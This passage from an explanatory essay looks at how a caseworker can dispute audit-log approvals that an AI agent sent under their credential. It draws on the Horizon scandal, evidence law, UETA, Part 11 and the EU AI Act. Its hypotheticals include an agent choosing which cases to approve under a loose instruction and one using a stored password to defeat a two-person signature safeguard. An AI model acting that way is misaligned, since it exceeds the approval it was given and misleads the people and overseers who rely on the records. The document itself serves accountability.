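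Approving a batch shows that the person decided only if the batch is a fixed list. The email policy in *Auditable Claims* lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, but the grant must list every document, and grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. With a passkey, Reyes could sign the fingerprint of a list containing each case, payee and amount, and adding a 213th case would change the fingerprint. An instruction such as "clear the simple ones" provides no fixed list to sign, because the agent chooses the cases afterward. It is a standing permission, even if the office's software labels it an approval.

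How easily someone can undo an action should also affect the choice. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes sending certain kinds of action to a person who must respond while the action can still be reversed. The framework was tested on a simulated purchasing task, which provides little evidence of how well people review real requests, but the principle is still sensible for the benefits office. If payments leave overnight, Reyes can check a batch in the afternoon and cancel the doubtful ones. An instant transfer or a payment to a new account should have its own approval.

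Some decisions can't be approved in a batch after checking only a sample. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case argue that the law required a doctor to review each claim individually. If they are right, no sampling method would have satisfied it, however many errors it caught. Where the office may use batches, the log should record each batch approval as one. "Approved by dreyes in a batch of 212, of which 30 opened" is a much weaker claim than "approved by dreyes", and someone disputing case 4471 would know from it to ask first whether that case was among the 30.

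## How can a person wrongly named in a log dispute it?

Reyes can say that someone or something else approved case 4471, but most of the records that could confirm this belong to the office and its suppliers. Hundreds of people who ran branches of the British Post Office had the same difficulty, and courts wrongly convicted them on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The case involved no AI, but it is relevant because staff at another company could enter transactions that looked like the branch's own.

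### What Fujitsu could do in a subpostmaster's name

Subpostmasters ran branches under contract and used Horizon from 2000 to record their sales and payments. Every four or five weeks, the cash and stock in a branch had to match Horizon's figures. If money seemed to be missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Its lawyers wrote in 2016 that investigations had "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct in branches".

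Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued, and the High Court held a separate trial about Horizon itself. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that bugs had caused errors in branch accounts many times. It also found that Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent.

Subpostmasters had to accept the Post Office's corrections in the branch, but Fujitsu could insert transactions without their acceptance. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether subpostmasters could have recognised an inserted transaction, for instance by a counter number above 32. A Fujitsu witness then confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

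Fujitsu's own logs could not make up for this. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users (staff with unusually broad access) before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. The experts for both sides agreed that even the later logs were not useful evidence about remote access. Fujitsu also had paperwork for changes to branch data, but staff completed a fair amount of it afterwards, and in many cases the person who raised a change was also meant to monitor it.

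The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of one powerful role between 2009 and 2019, or about one every working day. Fujitsu's witnesses described this as support work, and the count doesn't show how many uses altered a branch's accounts. Fraser found that such access had sometimes affected accounts, but made no findings about any individual subpostmaster's losses.

Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and could print them on till rolls. If an error occurred on the first day of a five-week period and the subpostmaster noticed it on the last, a 42-day log left one week to investigate. Only Fujitsu's audit data recorded which keys someone had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which had a system of charges for such requests. Subpostmasters therefore depended on the Post Office, which was accusing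 them, for the most useful evidence.

The Post Office did not always want to investigate criticism of Horizon. In July 2016, its chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on a critic's claims about the system, but a colleague called off the work the same day. The Post Office never explained the decision to the court.

The first volume of a public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, highlights the human impact of the misuse of computer evidence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The 2019 judgment is the better source on how remote access worked.

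### What the presumption about computers covers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), used to put the burden on anyone who relied on a computer's statement. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement.

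In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and whoever relies on the evidence then has to prove that it was. But an opinion article in Computer Weekly points out that a defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the computer system.

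Rebutting the presumption that the computer was working properly would not help Reyes much, because the case system correctly logged the account that the credential belonged to. Reyes can accept this and still deny having approved the case, because the presumption does not extend to who was using the dreyes account.

A court or manager could easily miss that distinction. Testimony from the office's expert that the case system had no faults may sound like evidence that Reyes approved the case, but it is equally consistent with an agent having approved it. It is therefore better for the defence to ask which programs could present a credential for dreyes, and what evidence rules each of them out, than to attack the software in general.

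The old section 69 came closer to addressing the problem because it also covered improper use. An agent that took somebody else's token might have counted as an improper user, but one that ran through a connector exactly as the supplier intended probably would not have. Even the old rule could therefore have allowed the misleading entry for case 4471 into evidence.

### The attempt to change it

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. An audit entry is hard to classify because software writes it, as Horizon's software produced the branch accounts, but the office could argue that it merely captures a click. A reform based on this distinction would need to specify which category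 audit entries belong to.

In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, supported an earlier version in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because AI and deepfakes are reaching the criminal courts.

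Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on March 10. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression from a meeting with the minister that she was determined to act instead through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and UK Parliament (2026) lists the Act's published text under May 8. Without the amendment, the Act left the presumption in place, and reform depended on what the rules would require.

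The main objection to removing the presumption is that having to prove every system reliable could slow the courts, because so many prosecutions use computer evidence. Arbuthnot responded with three examples from the minister's own letter. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. He argued that criminal courts in these countries have not come to a halt.

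These comparisons are good evidence that stricter rules are workable, but such rules might not protect Reyes. The log for case 4471 is unaltered, and the case system could pass a test of whether it copies account names into entries correctly. To protect Reyes, a rule would also have to address what the name in an entry is evidence of.

In the same debate, Arbuthnot asked the minister to deal with civil cases as well, which have separate procedural rules. Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a record "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged", as Parallel Parliament reports. A right to challenge computer evidence would be of limited use to a caseworker who can't get the logs.

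### Who has to prove what

In an English criminal court, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant did what it alleges. The presumption only spares it from proving that the computer worked. In a civil claim, the claimant normally has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. A workplace investigation can be much less formal, and a manager might act on the log entry alone, so Reyes may need to dispute the entry there long before it reaches any court.

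Under section 9 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Either side can use any kind of evidence to argue whose act it was, including evidence of how well a security procedure identifies people. The log entry for dreyes would therefore count as evidence that Reyes acted, and Reyes could weaken it by showing that an agent had the same credential.

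But the act's official commentary treats what a person's "electronic agent" (a program that acts without anyone reviewing each action) does as the person's own act. If Reyes set up the case assistant for personal convenience, an approval Reyes never saw might still be attributable to Reyes. If the office supplied the assistant and expected staff to use it, Reyes could argue that the assistant was the office's electronic agent.

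UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, takes a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes those actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. The model law applies only where a country enacts it, and only to contracts, so it would not decide a dispute about benefits. It would also leave open whether the user was the employee whose token the system presented or the employer that ran the system.

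Rules like these exist mainly so that someone can be held to a deal that software made. They may settle who is responsible without settling who decided. Reyes should therefore keep two claims separate: "I did not make this decision" and "I am not responsible for it". If Reyes had agreed to supervise the assistant, for example, the second claim could fail and the first could still succeed. An office that accepts only the first claim should still correct the record.

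### Rules on signatures, logging and oversight

None of the laws discussed here generally requires a log to distinguish an agent from the person whose credential it uses. The US drug regulator's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, come closest by forbidding this kind of sharing for electronic signatures. Each signature must be unique to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. If a signature doesn't use biometrics, only its genuine owner may use it, and companies must run their systems so that its use by anyone else would require at least two people to work together.

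An agent with a stored password could defeat that last safeguard without a collaborator. If Reyes worked at a drug company and an agent signed a test result with Reyes's credential, Reyes could argue that the company had violated Part 11. Part 11 also requires a time-stamped audit trail of what operators enter or change, but not a separate field for software acting in an operator's name. The trail could therefore name Reyes and show no sign of a violation. Part 11 applies only to records that the regulator's own requirements cover, so it would not help at the benefits office.

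The EU AI Act has broader logging rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Under the July 2026 amendment, the duties apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits, so a case assistant in an EU benefits office would probably have to comply from the earlier date.

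The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Logs from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for benefits decisions.

The Act's logging duty covers the AI system but not an ordinary case system that receives its requests, because that isn't an AI system. The assistant's log could correctly record that the assistant made 212 approvals while the case system attributed the same approvals to dreyes, and the Act would not require anyone to reconcile the two records. The duty would still help Reyes, because the assistant's log would have to exist. But the assistant's own software might write that log, so Reyes would need a second record to show that it was complete.

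Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This gives the office a reason to assign a caseworker to the assistant, and perhaps to put that caseworker's name beside each decision. The article doesn't require a record of what the caseworker saw before each approval, so the office could name Reyes as the overseer of case 4471 without being able to show that Reyes had any chance to oversee it.

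### Which records to ask for, and in what order

Reyes should first ask the office and its suppliers, in writing, to stop deleting anything relevant. The request should name the account, the disputed cases and the dates, and go back to March, when Reyes authorised the assistant. Reyes should also ask how long each log is kept, because the law sets few of these periods and most depend on the product and the office's settings.

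In the EU and the UK, people can also use data protection law to request their personal data, which should include many of the log entries under their name. The organization normally has one month to reply. GitHub keeps its record of Git events for seven days, so those entries could be gone before the reply arrives. A data request therefore can't replace the request to stop deletion.

The table puts the case system's full entry first because it contains the identifiers an investigator needs to search the other records. If the office won't preserve everything, Reyes should press it to preserve the gateway's and laptop's logs first, since these are likely to disappear soonest.

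| Order | Record | What it could show | How soon it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full case-system entry and any changes to it | The token ID, the client and the source of the request | The case may last for years, but detailed logs may last only days or weeks |
| 2 | The identity provider's sign-ins, tokens and grants | Which program received the token, and what Reyes had agreed to | Often within weeks |
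| 3 | The gateway's and connector's logs | Which machine and program sent the approval | Possibly within days, because these logs are large |
| 4 | The laptop's process and screen-lock logs | Whether an agent was running there, and whether the screen was locked | When newer entries overwrite them, or when the office resets the laptop |
| 5 | The harness's history and the model provider's copy | The instruction, the tool call and who started the run | The operator may be able to delete the history at any time, and the provider's period depends on its terms |
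| 6 | The agent's settings and versions on that date | Its instructions, model, owner and stored connections | At the next edit, if the product keeps no version history |
| 7 | Logs of administrators' access | Who else could act as dreyes or alter the entry | At the end of a period the office sets, if it keeps such logs at all |
| 8 | Evidence of approval, such as signed data and the text shown | Whether someone approved this case, and what the server sent them to read | Immediately, if the system checks a signature without storing it |
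| 9 | Similar complaints and known faults | Whether the same agent or connector has misattributed other decisions | No common period |

The first three records may be enough to correct the sender's name. If the approval came with a token that only the connector could have used, the office can make the correction without examining the laptop. To learn who decided, Reyes will usually also need the harness's history and the agent's settings. Reyes should ask for exports with every field rather than printed reports.

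The Horizon case shows why the last item belongs on the list. Fujitsu kept records of known errors but disclosed several thousand of them only during the trial and well after it. One subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could look careless or dishonest, but similar reports from other branches pointed to the software. If five of Reyes's colleagues also have approvals they don't recognise, all of which came through case-connector, the connector is a much better explanation than all six people forgetting what they approved.

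Some records won't exist. Lord Beamish told Parliament that when he first raised Capture, the system that preceded Horizon, the Post Office said it had no information about it. Campaigners and people who came forward helped reconstruct how it worked. A missing log doesn't prove Reyes's account, since it normally means the question can't be settled, but it can be evidence of poor controls. Neither side's experts could establish how often Fujitsu staff had used their access, and Fraser treated this as support for his conclusion that the controls had been inadequate.

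If Reyes succeeds, the office should keep the original entry and link a correction to it, such as "sent by case-connector using a token for dreyes; not reviewed by dreyes". Deleting the entry would remove evidence that the applicant or an auditor may need. The office should also correct any copies in staff files and performance reports, because a manager who reads only those won't see the correction in the case system.

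### When "the agent did it" is a false excuse

The same uncertainty can protect someone who is lying. Suppose Reyes's colleague Lopez approves a relative's case and later blames an AI agent. Lopez does use one, and the office's log contains only the account name, so nobody can immediately disprove the story.

The token is the best place to start. If the identity provider issued it to Lopez's browser, and the case system ties it to the approval, the connector didn't send the request. Lopez might reply that an agent was operating the browser. If so, the laptop's process log should show that agent running. An agent that uses a commercial model would also have had to send the page's contents to the model's provider. If the provider's complete records contain no request about the relative's case, the agent probably didn't choose to approve it. The lack of a request is much weaker evidence if Lopez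 could have used another provider or a model running on the laptop.

Lopez could also produce a harness history in which the agent approves the case. If the harness runs on Lopez's laptop, Lopez may be able to edit that file, so the file alone shouldn't clear Lopez. The investigator should compare it with the provider's copy of the model's replies and with the gateway's log. A tool call that appears only in Lopez's file would suggest someone invented it.

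For a cleverer excuse, Lopez could tell the agent to approve the relative's case and then say, truthfully, that the agent sent the request. The provider's copy of the prompt would be the most useful record. "Approve case 5120" would mean that Lopez chose the outcome, but if the prompt was "clear the simple ones", the agent may have chosen it. The prompt doesn't show who typed it, so the investigator would still need evidence that Lopez was using the laptop at the time.

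If the office requires a passkey signature for each payment, Lopez would have to explain how the agent got past that requirement. A signature for this payment from a phone the agent couldn't reach would rule out most versions of Lopez's account. Lopez could still claim that the phone had displayed the wrong case, which the office could check against the summary its server sent.

Blaming Reyes can also be convenient for the office, because it lets the office avoid admitting that it bought or configured an agent badly, just as blaming subpostmasters protected confidence in Horizon. When a problem in Horizon doubled a discrepancy in one branch's foreign currency, Fujitsu attributed it to user error, a choice Fraser called inexplicable. If the office requires records from Lopez before accepting that an agent acted, it should have to meet the same standard before blaming Reyes.
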